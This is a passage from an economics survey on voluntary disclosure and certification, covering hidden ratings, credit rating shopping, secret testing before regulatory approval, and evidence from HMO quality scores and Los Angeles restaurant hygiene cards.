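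A coarse label also hides some information. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers awarding a simple pass, such as Underwriters Laboratory, usually keep the exact test results confidential. In the example above, however, withholding this detail from buyers leads more sellers to seek grades.

### Why certifiers don't publish rejections

Farhi and colleagues study certifiers that reveal only which applicants passed. Most academic journals, for example, don't disclose which papers they rejected. A failed applicant can then apply to an easier certifier, which may not know about the rejection.

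To put numbers on their model, suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, and the seller doesn't know which. A strict certifier passes only products worth 10, and a lenient one passes both. If the seller goes to the strict certifier first and the product fails, the sale happens a year later and the proceeds are worth 10% less.

If every seller went straight to the lenient certifier, its certificate would be worth 7. A seller that tried the strict certifier first would get 10 half the time and otherwise 7 a year later, for an average of 8.15 after discounting for the delay. Every seller therefore tries the strict certifier first. But buyers then infer that a product with a lenient certificate failed the strict test, so that certificate is worth only 4. Sellers now average 6.8, less than the 7 they would get if they all went straight to the lenient certifier.

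If the strict certifier had to publish its rejections, sellers who tried it first would get at most 6.8, so they would go straight to the lenient one and get 7. They would gain 0.2 each, but buyers could no longer tell the products worth 10 from those worth 4. As with compulsory publication in the ownership model, buyers learn less because sellers respond to the rule by choosing a different test.

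The strict certifier would never choose to publish its rejections. If it had no competitors at its level, it could charge up to 1.15 if it kept them secret. It would get no customers at any price if it published them. Secrecy encourages sellers to apply and also damages the lenient certificate's reputation, which makes the strict one more valuable.

### Who pays and who chooses

Farhi and colleagues find that certifiers hide bad results because sellers choose the certifier, not because sellers pay. When they change their model so that buyers pay, certifiers still keep rejections secret, because a certifier that published them would get no applicants. College entrance exams fit this explanation. Colleges decide which exams count, and the exams used to report every attempt. In 2009 the College Board began letting students pick which SAT scores to send, and critics suspected it feared losing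 students to the ACT, which already allowed this.

Stahl and Strausz argue that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification, because a seller's choice to go without a certificate is bad news about quality, whereas a missing certificate under buyer-paid certification shows only that the buyer didn't ask for one. Buyers also pay more for an inspection when they are less sure of the quality, so a certifier that sells to them profits from keeping them unsure. This case for seller-paid certification is strong where sellers know their quality, as they do in Stahl and Strausz's model. But in the ownership model, such sellers have no use for a right to hide results, so the comparison leaves out the situation in which suppression does harm, where sellers don't know their quality.

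Who pays for a rating can also affect what it measures. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026), ratings that investors buy concentrate on aspects of the firm that its managers can't change, since these are the most useful for trading. Ratings that the firm buys also reflect the managers' effort, so the share price rewards good work. Banning ratings paid for by firms might therefore give investors more precise information but leave companies worse run. In Albano and Lizzeri's earlier *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), a certifier leads a seller to produce better goods than it otherwise would, though not as good as if buyers could see the quality for themselves.

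### How well the assumptions hold

Like Dye's model, the ownership model predicts fewer hidden grades than the "majority" that S&P reported. The share of grades hidden is 6% in the example and peaks at about 11% even with θ close to one half, its upper limit in the model. If quality is spread evenly, no version of the model can predict a majority, because the market never values a silent firm above the average firm, and the firms that buy ratings are better than average.

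The gap narrows if, as Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest, many firms have never heard of the certifier. These firms show no rating, but they aren't hiding a bad one. If they make up nearly the whole market, a firm that shows no rating is valued at almost 0.5. With θ at 0.4 and a rating that costs only 0.05, the share of hidden ratings then rises from about 2% to 27%. S&P's governance scores were a new product in 2003, so this may be part of the explanation.

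Trusting investors, who pay 0.5 for any silent firm, have the same effect on what firms do, but these investors lose money. At the original cost of 0.2, they also make firms less likely to buy ratings. Only 24% buy one, since a firm can get the average price without it. Firms hide just 4% of these ratings, but that doesn't mean investors are safe, because they overpay by about 0.09 for every silent firm, and three-quarters of all firms are silent.

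The assumption of honest grades is harder to defend when the certifier depends on the client for its evidence. Stahl and Strausz mention Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester that used to order its samples from manufacturers. It found that they had manipulated the samples, and now buys the products in shops. S&P could not do the same for its governance scores, which relied on long discussions with the company's own executives. The risk of bribery also depends on how much the certifier reveals. As *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out, nobody would bribe a certifier like Lizzeri's, whose certificates reveal almost nothing. But where sellers choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to improve quality, and this also gives them a reason to bribe it for a false grade.

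Free renegotiation is also doubtful, because a certifier with many clients might protect its reputation by refusing to make exceptions. Farhi and colleagues assume that certifiers stick to the disclosure policies they announce. This commitment matters a great deal for a monopolist, as the contrast with Lizzeri shows, but it matters less under competition if hiring remains secret. Suppose one of the two certifiers in the worked example could bind itself to publish every grade, and charged the same fee as its competitor. Any firm with a signal below about 0.67 could still get a grade worth hiding, so it would go to the competitor.

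## Picking the best of several grades

In the ownership model, a certifier measures a firm's value exactly, so a second rating would repeat the first. Real certifiers make mistakes, so two honest ones often give the same firm different grades. The firm can then collect several grades and publish only the favourable ones, which is called *rating shopping*. Even if each grade is unbiased, the published ones are too high on average because the firm chose them for being high.

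Suppose a firm is worth 0.5 and each certifier's grade is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A single grade then averages 0.5, which is correct. If the firm gets N independent grades, the chance that all of them fall below some number x is x^N, so the chance that the highest is above x is 1 − x^N. Adding this up over every x from 0 to 1 gives

average highest grade = 1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1)

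With two grades the higher one averages 0.67, and with nine the highest averages 0.9, though the firm is still worth 0.5.

In practice small errors are more common than large ones, so a normal distribution is more realistic. The table gives results for both cases. The last three columns are in units of the typical error (the standard deviation) of a single grade.

| Number of grades (N) | Average highest grade, uniform case | Average overstatement by the highest grade, normal case | Typical error left after correcting the highest grade | Typical error of the average of all N grades |
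|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

If the typical error is one notch, the step between neighbouring credit ratings such as A and A+, the best of five grades is 1.16 notches too high on average. A reader who knows that there were five can deduct 1.16 notches and will typically still be wrong by 0.67 of a notch, which is less than the full notch for a single, unselected grade. Seeing all five would be better still, but selection does fairly little harm to a reader who knows how many grades there were.

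A reader who doesn't know N cannot make this correction. If half of all firms get one grade and half shop around and publish the best of five, published grades are 0.58 notches too high on average. A sceptical reader who deducts 0.58 from every grade is right on average, but undervalues single-grade firms by 0.58 and overvalues shoppers by the same amount. A trusting reader deducts nothing and overvalues shoppers by 1.16. Both readers lose information, and the trusting reader's estimates are also biased. The same calculation applies to AI leaderboards when a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score.

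These figures assume that certifiers make independent errors. Agencies that read the same accounts and use similar methods will make some of the same mistakes, and an issuer cannot avoid a shared mistake by choosing among them. If three quarters of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the overstatement is half what the table shows.

### Complex assets and trusting investors

Issuers, the companies and banks that sell bonds, had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that ratings shopping began to inflate ratings only in the years before the financial crisis because assets had become more complex. Agencies rarely disagree much about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little from a second opinion. They disagree more about a complex security, so the best of several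 ratings is further from the truth.

The table shows how this could happen suddenly. With two ratings, the higher one is too high by 0.56 of the typical error. If a second rating costs the issuer as much as it would gain from half a notch, shopping pays only when the typical error is more than about 0.9 notches. The typical error in a market could stay below that level for decades and then rise above it when a new kind of security arrived, even if the agencies were as honest as before and the same parties paid them.

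The argument depends on investors who take ratings at face value. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market with both these trusting investors and sophisticated ones who understand the issuer's motives. Even a competent fund manager may take ratings at face value if their pay depends little on how their investments perform, or if regulation requires them to buy assets with good ratings. In the model, an issuer sees each agency's report before deciding whether to pay for it, and the agency publishes the report only if the issuer pays.

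Suppose that half of all investments are good and that each agency's report is right 80% of the time. With one agency, 20% of bad investments get a good report. With two, 36% get at least one good report. An issuer with one good report and one bad report publishes the good one, and trusting investors then think the investment has an 80% chance of being good. Sophisticated investors know that a second agency wrote a report and can guess that it was bad, so they correctly put the chance at 50%.

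Bolton and colleagues find that, in a broad range of cases, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, even though two honest reports contain more information than one. They judge efficiency from a sophisticated investor's point of view, so a trusting investor's mistake counts as a loss even if that investor was happy to buy.

The agencies in this model can also inflate ratings. They do so when the fee is larger than the future business they expect to lose if the investment defaults and exposes the lie. Inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments default. Paying agencies in advance, whatever they report, would remove this temptation. Issuers could still choose among honest reports, so Bolton and colleagues also favour compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produces.

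### Investors who expect shopping

In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that there was a lot of rating shopping and added, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired" (quoted in Bolton and colleagues). Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show that investors' ignorance of this is enough to bias published ratings, even if every investor is rational and every agency is honest.

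In one of their illustrations, a project costs 1. Four projects in ten are good and return 2, and the rest return nothing. Nobody, including the issuer, knows which are good, but each of two agencies can rate a project high or low and is right 90% of the time. After one high rating, a project has an 86% chance of being good, so it is worth 1.71. It is worth 1.96 after two high ratings, but only 0.80 after one high and one low, which is less than it costs.

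If investors can see which agencies the issuer has approached, unraveling applies, so the issuer hides nothing and buys only one rating. If approaches are secret, an issuer with a high first rating has a reason to try the second agency. Suppose investors still pay 1.71 for a project with one high rating. The second rating has a 79% chance of being high too, which would raise the price to 1.96. If it is low, the issuer hides it and still sells for 1.71. The secret attempt is therefore worth about 0.20 to the issuer before the fee. It is worth only 0.04 to society, from the bad projects that a second rating would stop if people acted on it.

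Rational investors expect issuers to hide low ratings, so they pay less. In the equilibrium that Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate, 68% of issuers with a high first rating buy a second. An investor who sees one high rating therefore knows there is a 31% chance that the issuer is hiding a low one, and pays 1.43 instead of 1.71. Investors break even, but issuers who bought only one rating receive less than their projects are worth, much like the untested firms in Dye's model.

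In Dye's model, suppression only moved money from one firm to another, but here it also leads to projects that are worth less than they cost. An issuer with one high and one low rating goes ahead with a project that costs 1 and is worth 0.80, because it can hide the low rating and sell the project for 1.43. This happens with about 6% of all projects, none of which would be funded if investors could see both ratings.

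Issuers would be better off if they could credibly promise not to shop for ratings, but they can't when agencies keep their clients secret. The agencies benefit from this secrecy because an issuer will pay more for a rating it can hide. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, when each agency can choose whether to reveal its clients, they won't both keep doing so if the second rating is cheap enough to produce. The agency that would otherwise get no business does better by offering secrecy at a higher fee.

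If agencies were always right, a second rating would add no information and no issuer would buy one. But even a small error can be enough if ratings are cheap to produce and the share of good projects falls in the right range. Complexity therefore matters less here than it does for Skreta and Veldkamp.

The models differ most on who loses money when issuers shop for ratings. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, and in Bolton and colleagues' when investors are trusting, buyers overpay for securities whose issuers have shopped. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, buyers protect themselves at the expense of issuers who have nothing to hide. The models also differ on competition. Bolton and colleagues see a second agency as a cause of shopping, whereas Sangiorgi and Spatt find that two agencies work well as long as investors can see which ones the issuer has approached.

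Bond yields can test the first disagreement. A buyer who suspects a rating is too high will offer less for the bond, which raises its yield. If bonds with shopped ratings turn out riskier than their ratings suggest but yield no more than other bonds with the same rating, buyers were fooled.

### Evidence from corporate bonds

Companies seem to favour the agencies that rate them more generously. Kronlund (2010, last revised 2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generous S&P, Moody's and Fitch each were to a given company compared with the other two, then looked at which of them rated the company's new bonds. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. For these, according to the paper's internet appendix, the agency that had rated the company's earlier bonds highest was 11.5 to 18.2 percentage points more likely to rate the new bond than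 the agency that had rated them lowest. This is a large difference, since the average chance with three agencies is about a third. The estimate comes from 23,195 bond-agency pairs, and the lower figure allows for yearly changes in each agency's overall popularity. For bonds with two ratings, the difference was only 2 to 3 points, which could easily be chance.

A company can also get this result without buying a rating and hiding it, by going back to the agency that rated it generously last time. When an agency was relatively generous to a company in one year, it had also been generous the year before in 76% to 81% of cases, depending on the agency. Bolton and colleagues note in a footnote that compulsory disclosure would not stop this implicit shopping, since there is no hidden rating to disclose.

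Kronlund finds that issuers also often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. In the appendix, S&P ratings that arrived after the sale are an estimated 0.06 to 0.31 of a notch lower than would otherwise be expected for the same bond. This average difference is small, but it may combine many ratings that were late for ordinary reasons with a few that were delayed on purpose.

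The bonds with upward-biased ratings later had more downgrades and defaults. But investors had demanded higher yields when they bought these bonds, so they had not simply believed the ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* similarly reports that investors asked for higher yields when the rating a company had paid for was more favourable than one from an agency that investors paid. Some companies with favourable ratings responded by borrowing from lenders who knew them well instead of selling bonds to the public. Sangiorgi and Spatt predict this kind of cost, because a company with an honest high rating also suffers if buyers distrust high ratings.

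Both findings are evidence against corporate bond buyers taking ratings at face value. But they don't show that yields rose enough to cover the extra risk, and a minority of buyers could still have trusted the ratings.

Another result in Kronlund's appendix fits Sangiorgi and Spatt's model less well. The model implies that a bond with one high rating should default more often than a bond with two, partly because its issuer may be hiding something. Among about 59,000 corporate bonds, those with two or three ratings were not significantly more or less likely to default within five years than those with one, after allowing for the level of the rating. Perhaps issuers in this market have little to hide, since large bonds normally carry ratings from both S&P and Moody's and the agencies find most bonds fairly easy to judge. Kronlund does find more shopping among complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp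 would expect.

### Shopping or catering

If complexity encourages shopping, shopping should be worst in structured finance. A bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called *tranches*, some of which take losses before others. A tranche's safety depends on how many of the loans default together, which is hard to estimate. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that when these ratings collapsed in the financial crisis, tranches rated by only one agency were the most likely to be downgraded, and their ratings fell further.

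Shopping would make projects with one high rating fail more often than projects with two, but that gap is weaker evidence of shopping than it looks. One high rating is a less reliable sign of quality than two even if nobody hides anything. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's illustration, a project with two high ratings fails about 2% of the time. A project with one fails 29% of the time, or 14% if no ratings are hidden, so roughly half of the gap would remain without shopping. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know which ratings issuers sought, and issuers don't reveal that.

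Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite pattern in 2013 for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured products built from bonds or from tranches of other deals. CDOs rated by more agencies had lower yields, so buyers thought they were safer, but they were more likely to default. Sangiorgi and Spatt, who describe these findings in a footnote, acknowledge that the defaults fit neither shopping nor accurate pricing by investors.

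The rival explanation is *catering*, in which an agency relaxes its standards to match a competitor and keep the issuer's business. If all the agencies do this, a second or third high rating offers much less reassurance than buyers think. Unlike shopping, which requires only honest mistakes, catering is a form of inflation. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), which studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, makes the same distinction and treats shopping as an alternative to rule out before blaming the agencies.

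Other research on structured products also points towards catering. Griffin and Tang, in work that Bolton and colleagues cite, found that agencies often adjusted the output of their credit models before settling on a rating, and that the adjustments tended to raise the rating. He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to large issuers of structured products. Shopping alone gives an agency no reason to favour large issuers, but catering does, because the agency has more to lose by offending them.

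Some of the evidence fits both shopping and catering. When Moody's raised its standards for commercial mortgage deals, its share of that market fell from 75% to 25%, according to a 2007 press report that Sangiorgi and Spatt cite. Issuers who left for a more generous agency were shopping, and by leaving they gave every agency a reason to cater to issuers. Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share in corporate bonds, ratings rose and became less closely related to yields. Bolton and colleagues take this as a sign that competition made ratings worse, while Sangiorgi and Spatt think it suggests investors noticed.

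A policy of publishing every rating an issuer obtained would let investors see how many there were and, if the ratings were honest, correct for the selection. If the agencies had all relaxed their standards, the extra ratings would be inflated too.

### Ratings that only chosen investors see

Investors can protect themselves from ratings shopping by demanding higher yields, but this works only if they want an accurate rating. Some have reason to want a generous one. In the United States, the capital an insurance company must hold against a bond depends partly on the bond's rating, so a higher rating lets the insurer hold less. An insurer might doubt a rating and demand a higher yield, but still be glad to have the rating.

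Outsiders can compare the public ratings that different agencies give the same company, as Kronlund did. But many insurers also hold bonds with a *private letter rating*, which only selected investors see. The issuer can shop for such a rating as easily as for a public one, and the investors who see it may be the ones whose capital requirement it reduces. The insurer's policyholders then bear part of the risk of an overrated bond, even though they did not see the rating and had no say in the price.

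## How the right to hide results changes what gets tested

If firms had to publish every grade they obtained, a firm could avoid a bad grade by not getting tested, and then nobody would learn anything, including the firm. This is the best argument for letting certified parties control their results.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) argue that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test its product and disclose the results only if disclosure is compulsory. In their model, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers take silence as bad news, so sellers test and disclose. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers believe a seller who claims not to know the quality, so the seller has no reason to test.

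### When a test costs money

Suppose a firm doesn't know its own worth, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A test that costs c would measure it exactly. If the firm has to publish the result, its price after the test will be 0.5 on average, the same as its price without a test. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about averages, gains nothing from the test, so it won't pay for it.

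A firm that can test in secret and hide the result never gets less than t, the value of silence. It does better than t only if its grade is higher, which has a chance of 1 − t, and the average improvement is then (1 − t)/2. The test is therefore worth

(1 − t)²/2

The more firms buyers expect to have been tested, the less they pay for a silent one, and the more a test is worth.

| Share of firms that buyers expect to have been tested | Value of silence (t) | Gain from a secret test, before its cost |
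|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 66% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| All | 0 | 0.50 |

If the test costs less than 0.125, every firm gets tested, because testing is profitable even if no other firm does it. If it costs between 0.125 and 0.5, either all firms or none may test, depending on what buyers expect. At a cost of 0.2, for example, testing is profitable only if buyers expect more than about 66% of firms to have been tested.

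When every firm tests, unraveling leads them to publish even the bad results. The average price is still 0.5, so firms are worse off on average by the cost of the test, c, than if none had tested. But a firm that skipped the test would get a price of zero. Compulsory publication would let firms skip the test without that penalty, so an industry might welcome the rule because it would end testing.

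The right to hide a result encourages testing only if the test itself is secret. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, point out that if buyers could see which test a seller had chosen, the seller would rather not pay for one. A public register of tests could therefore discourage testing even if firms didn't have to publish the results. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, describes a 2009 model of clinical trials by Dahm and colleagues in which a compulsory trial register combined with voluntary publication of results can produce full transparency, but makes companies less willing to run trials.

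Compulsory publication stops all testing in this example because firms know nothing about their own quality. Firms that expect a good grade still have a reason to get tested, so in the earlier example, where firms had a rough idea of their worth, the same rule only reduced the share that bought ratings from 56% to 49%.

### Whether the extra tests are worth having

More testing can be wasteful. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from *mere foreknowledge*, which only reveals early what it is worth. The tests in the example above provide mere foreknowledge. Each one uses up c without producing anything, and only changes which firms get a high price.

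Shavell concludes that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. Buyers, however, may need to be allowed to stay silent. If an oil company had to tell a landowner what its survey found, the owner would raise the price and the company would have no reason to do the survey. A seller doesn't need this protection, because a buyer will pay more for land that comes with a useful survey.

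This conclusion assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that if sellers start out better informed, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. For example, a seller who already suspects bad news might avoid a useful survey if they had to share the result with the buyer.

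Matthews and Postlewaite ask whether consumers should want to know a product's quality before they buy it. If the goods already exist, information can't improve them and only makes the better ones more expensive. Buyers gain from this if money is more useful to them when the product turns out to be bad. The owner of a faulty car, for example, needs money for repairs, so it helps to have bought the car cheaply. But if money is more useful to people with good products, such as the owner of a reliable car who wants to travel, buyers may prefer that everyone pays the same price and learns the quality later. In the simplest version of the model, firms and consumers agree on whether buyers should know the quality before the sale.

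### Running several tests in secret

When a firm can choose which of several results to show, sceptical readers can end up better informed, because they ask for more evidence.

Herresthal gives an example in which a company can run up to two free tests and wants approval whatever they show. Suppose its product has a 60% chance of being safe, each test is right three times out of four, and the regulator approves products that are at least 80% likely to be safe. If the regulator can see the tests, the company runs one and stops if the result is good, since a good result raises the chance that the product is safe to 82%. The regulator approves 55% of products, and 18% of those are unsafe.

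If testing is secret, the company runs both tests and would like to show only a good result. But a product with at least one good result out of two is only 76% likely to be safe, so the regulator insists on seeing two good results. It now approves 36% of products, and 7% of those are unsafe. The regulator makes better decisions, and the company gets fewer approvals.

Research is costly in the model in *Disclosure of research results* (Henry, 2009), but secrecy has a similar effect. If readers expect a company to have run twenty trials and it shows only twelve, they assume that the other eight went badly. The company therefore has to run and publish all twenty. It does more research than it would if readers could see how much it was doing, and is worse off. The extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can do harm by reducing it. Henry also finds that the company does withhold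 evidence in some situations, where the argument for compulsory disclosure is stronger.

A company may also be able to design its own tests. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) finds that secrecy again gives readers better information and makes persuasion less likely. According to Herresthal, the company in that model runs a single, more informative test so that readers can believe it would not have kept trying after a bad result. Secrecy doesn't always hurt the company, though. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), readers don't know how many tests the company can run, yet under general conditions it does as well as if it could commit in advance to how it would test and report.

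Secrecy causes more trouble when readers will look at only a few results. *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies a sender who can keep running imperfect tests and hide the failures. The sender can still persuade readers by showing enough successes, if the tests are precise. Suppose a good product passes 80% of the time, a bad one passes 20% of the time, and each test costs 0.05. Getting ten passes costs about 0.63 on average for a good product and 2.5 for a bad one. If approval is worth 1, only good products are likely to reach ten passes. But if approval is worth 10, testing a bad product until it passes ten times is worthwhile, so readers should ask for more passes. If a report has room for only ten, the sender can't persuade them.

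All of these results depend on readers being sceptical. In the two-test example, a regulator that took one good result at face value would approve 74% of products, and 24% of those would be unsafe, which is worse than when testing was open. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), senders chose what evidence to show, and some receivers did not fully account for this selection, so secrecy is riskier for readers than it is in the models.

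### When both sides gain from secrecy

Herresthal also finds cases where secrecy helps the company as well as the regulator. This happens only when they agree about clearly safe and clearly dangerous products but disagree about those in between.

Now suppose that the product is 90% likely to be safe and that the company can run three free tests, each right three times out of four. The regulator still wants at least an 80% chance of safety, while the company would want to sell at 40% or more. One bad result reduces the chance of safety to 75%, two reduce it to 50%, and three reduce it to 25%, so only three bad results would convince the company to withdraw the product.

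The regulator would approve the product without any tests, but would reject it after two bad results, whatever the third test showed. The company would still want to sell the product after those two results, so if the regulator can see the tests, the company doesn't run any.

The company can safely run all three tests in secret. It withdraws the product if they are all bad, and otherwise shows the regulator one good result. The regulator knows the company may be hiding two bad results, but a product the company hasn't withdrawn is 94% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves it.

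The table compares these outcomes with those under a rule that requires the company to run all three tests and publish the results. In the last two columns, each safe product kept off the market counts as a loss of 1. Each unsafe product on the market counts as a loss of 4 for the regulator and about 0.67 for the company, because their standards are 80% and 40%, respectively.

| Per 100 products | Unsafe products sold | Safe products kept off the market | Regulator's loss | Company's loss |
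|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing optional and open | 10.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Testing optional and secret | 5.8 | 1.4 | 24.5 | 5.3 |
| Three tests required and published | 1.6 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 15.1 |

Secrecy helps here only because the company cares somewhat about safety. If it wanted to sell a product with only a 20% chance of being safe, it would never withdraw a product, and its secret tests would be useless to the regulator. If two bad results were enough to change its mind about selling, it would be willing to test openly. In a later version of the paper, Herresthal (2022) adds that the company can benefit from secrecy only if the regulator is already inclined to keep the product on the market.

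### Choosing an easy test

The right to hide results also affects which test a seller chooses. DeMarzo and colleagues study sellers who choose a test in secret, knowing that it may fail to produce a result. A seller with a bad result can claim to have none, as in Dye's model.

They find that sellers choose the test for which buyers pay the least when a seller reports no result. Suppose buyers expect sellers to use test A and pay 0.4 when a seller reports nothing, but would pay only 0.3 if they knew sellers were using test B. A seller that secretly switches to test B still gets 0.4 when it hides a result, so it gains from switching. Sellers lack this incentive only when they already use the test with the lowest price for unreported results.

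Sellers who can hide results prefer accurate and reliable tests, because buyers think worse of silence when there are fewer innocent explanations for it. But sellers gain nothing from accuracy among the grades they would publish anyway. A pass/fail test serves them just as well as an exact grade, and is often cheaper, if the pass mark is set at the value buyers assign to a product with no published result. Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, also finds that a party that can withhold results chooses a pass/fail test when testing often produces no evidence.

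Sellers choose a pass mark lower than the one that would inform buyers most. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the test produces a result half the time, sellers set the pass mark at 0.41, and the test removes about 21% of buyers' uncertainty, measured by the average squared error of the price. A pass mark of 0.62 would remove 27%. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum standard for certificates. They show that when testing is costly, a suitable standard can inform buyers better and also reduce total spending on tests, because fewer sellers take them.

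### When firms would test anyway

Compulsory publication can't deter testing if testing is also compulsory. In the table above, the regulator does best when it requires the company to run all three tests and publish the results, although this keeps many safe products off the market. Allowing secrecy looked better only when compared with a rule that let the company avoid testing.

Drug companies must run trials to get a new drug approved, but they can drop a project or skip an optional trial. The evidence on how they respond to disclosure rules is mixed. According to a summary by the French business school NEOMA, a 2025 paper by Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh found that compulsory reporting of trials led to safer new drugs but fewer of them. The fall in new drugs fits the deterrence argument, but companies may also have read about their rivals' failures and abandoned similar projects. Wang's *Learning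 from Failure* found that companies started more trials after compulsory reporting was extended to trials of unapproved products. The increase came from trials of existing drugs rather than novel ones, so it doesn't rule out deterrence where the science is most uncertain.

The argument is also weaker if firms use test results to fix problems. Suppose a test in the first example also shows a firm how to make an improvement that adds 0.1 to its value. Under compulsory publication, the firm will pay for any test that costs less than 0.1, and those are the tests worth their cost to society. With a right to hide the result, it will pay for any test that costs less than 0.18, even if no other firm tests. If a test costs 0.15, the right to hide results therefore leads to more tests, but each costs society 0.05 more than it is worth.

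A firm has less reason to test if the fix would mainly protect other people. If the 0.1 goes to bystanders and the test costs 0.05, no firm will run the test under compulsory publication, even though it would be worth running. If firms can hide the result, every firm will run the test for the effect on its price. But a firm that hides a bad result has little reason to pay for a fix that benefits only bystanders, who can't press for one because they don't know about the problem.

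## What happens when display of a grade is optional

Hidden grades are hard to study because outsiders don't normally see them. Researchers have managed it in a few markets, either because a regulator kept the full list of grades or because firms had published their grades in an earlier year. These cases show how often firms withhold bad grades, but less clearly whether customers take this into account when a grade is missing.

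### Health plans that stopped reporting

In the late 1990s the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an American non-profit, collected quality scores from health maintenance organizations (HMOs), health plans that typically pay only for care from their own network of doctors. The scores measured things like how many children had completed their immunizations. An HMO could submit its scores, refuse to let NCQA publish them, and still be fully eligible for NCQA's accreditation.

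*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2002) tracked whether HMOs that published their scores one year did so again the next. Of the 329 that published in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew in 1998. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) withdrew in 1999. The odds of withdrawing were higher for plans in the bottom third for quality than for those in the top third, by a factor of 3.6 in 1998 and 5.7 in 1999.

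HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported the first of these figures as "between three and four times more likely", which is too strong. Odds are close to probabilities only when an event is rare, and here half the plans withdrew. If 35% of the top third had withdrawn, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that 66% of the bottom third withdrew, not quite twice as many. On seven of the nine individual measures, low scorers were significantly more likely to withdraw that year, and across the measures they were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely.

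Just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to NCQA, so a little over a quarter of the 1997 group had a score in 1998 and refused to publish it. Some of the others may have withdrawn because collecting the data was expensive.

The study has to use the previous year's score in place of the hidden one. McCormick and colleagues think this makes the link between low scores and withholding look weaker than it was, since a poor plan that improved would probably have kept publishing. They have no direct evidence of executives' motives, and some executives may have thought a comparison based on partly unaudited data was unfair. Critics complained to HealthDay that the data were old. By 2002, NCQA no longer let plans refuse publication and remain fully eligible for accreditation.

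NCQA also accredited HMOs and published every decision, including denials, so an HMO could avoid a bad result only by not applying. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) reports that 36% of HMOs had applied by the end of 1998, while about 30% published their quality scores in any given year. McCormick and colleagues report that NCQA rejected only 4% of applications in 1998. Either the standard was easy to meet or, as the ownership model would predict, weak plans did not apply.

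Jin followed 901 HMOs across 3,020 counties from 1991 to 1998. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one that applied for accreditation, and the first application came sooner. But a smaller share of the HMOs in those counties applied, and it was less likely that all of them did. Jin argues that an HMO with many rivals wants to look different from them, and that once some have disclosed, others do better by competing on something else. She warns that the link may not be causal, because whatever draws HMOs to a county may also affect their decisions to disclose.

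Many customers weren't looking at ratings at all, so it hardly matters here whether customers interpret a missing rating correctly. Many employers offered only one health plan, and even large employers chose mainly on cost. Jin also mentions her earlier finding that a good published rating raised an HMO's share of Medicare patients (those in the federal programme mainly for older people) and helped its local competitors too. This runs against the unraveling argument, in which one firm's good grade makes competitors that don't publish theirs look worse.

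### Los Angeles restaurants

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene cards in January 1998, after a television station filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, but each city in the county decided whether to require restaurants to display it. Some cities required it at once and others took months, and until a city did, its restaurants could choose not to display their cards.

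*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this difference in timing to compare the two regimes, matching inspection records to tax records for 13,544 restaurants over three years. The table gives its estimates of how the cards changed hygiene scores and revenue, relative to the period before the cards.

| | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
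| Revenue of A restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | +0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
| Revenue of C restaurants | −1% | Not clearly different from A |

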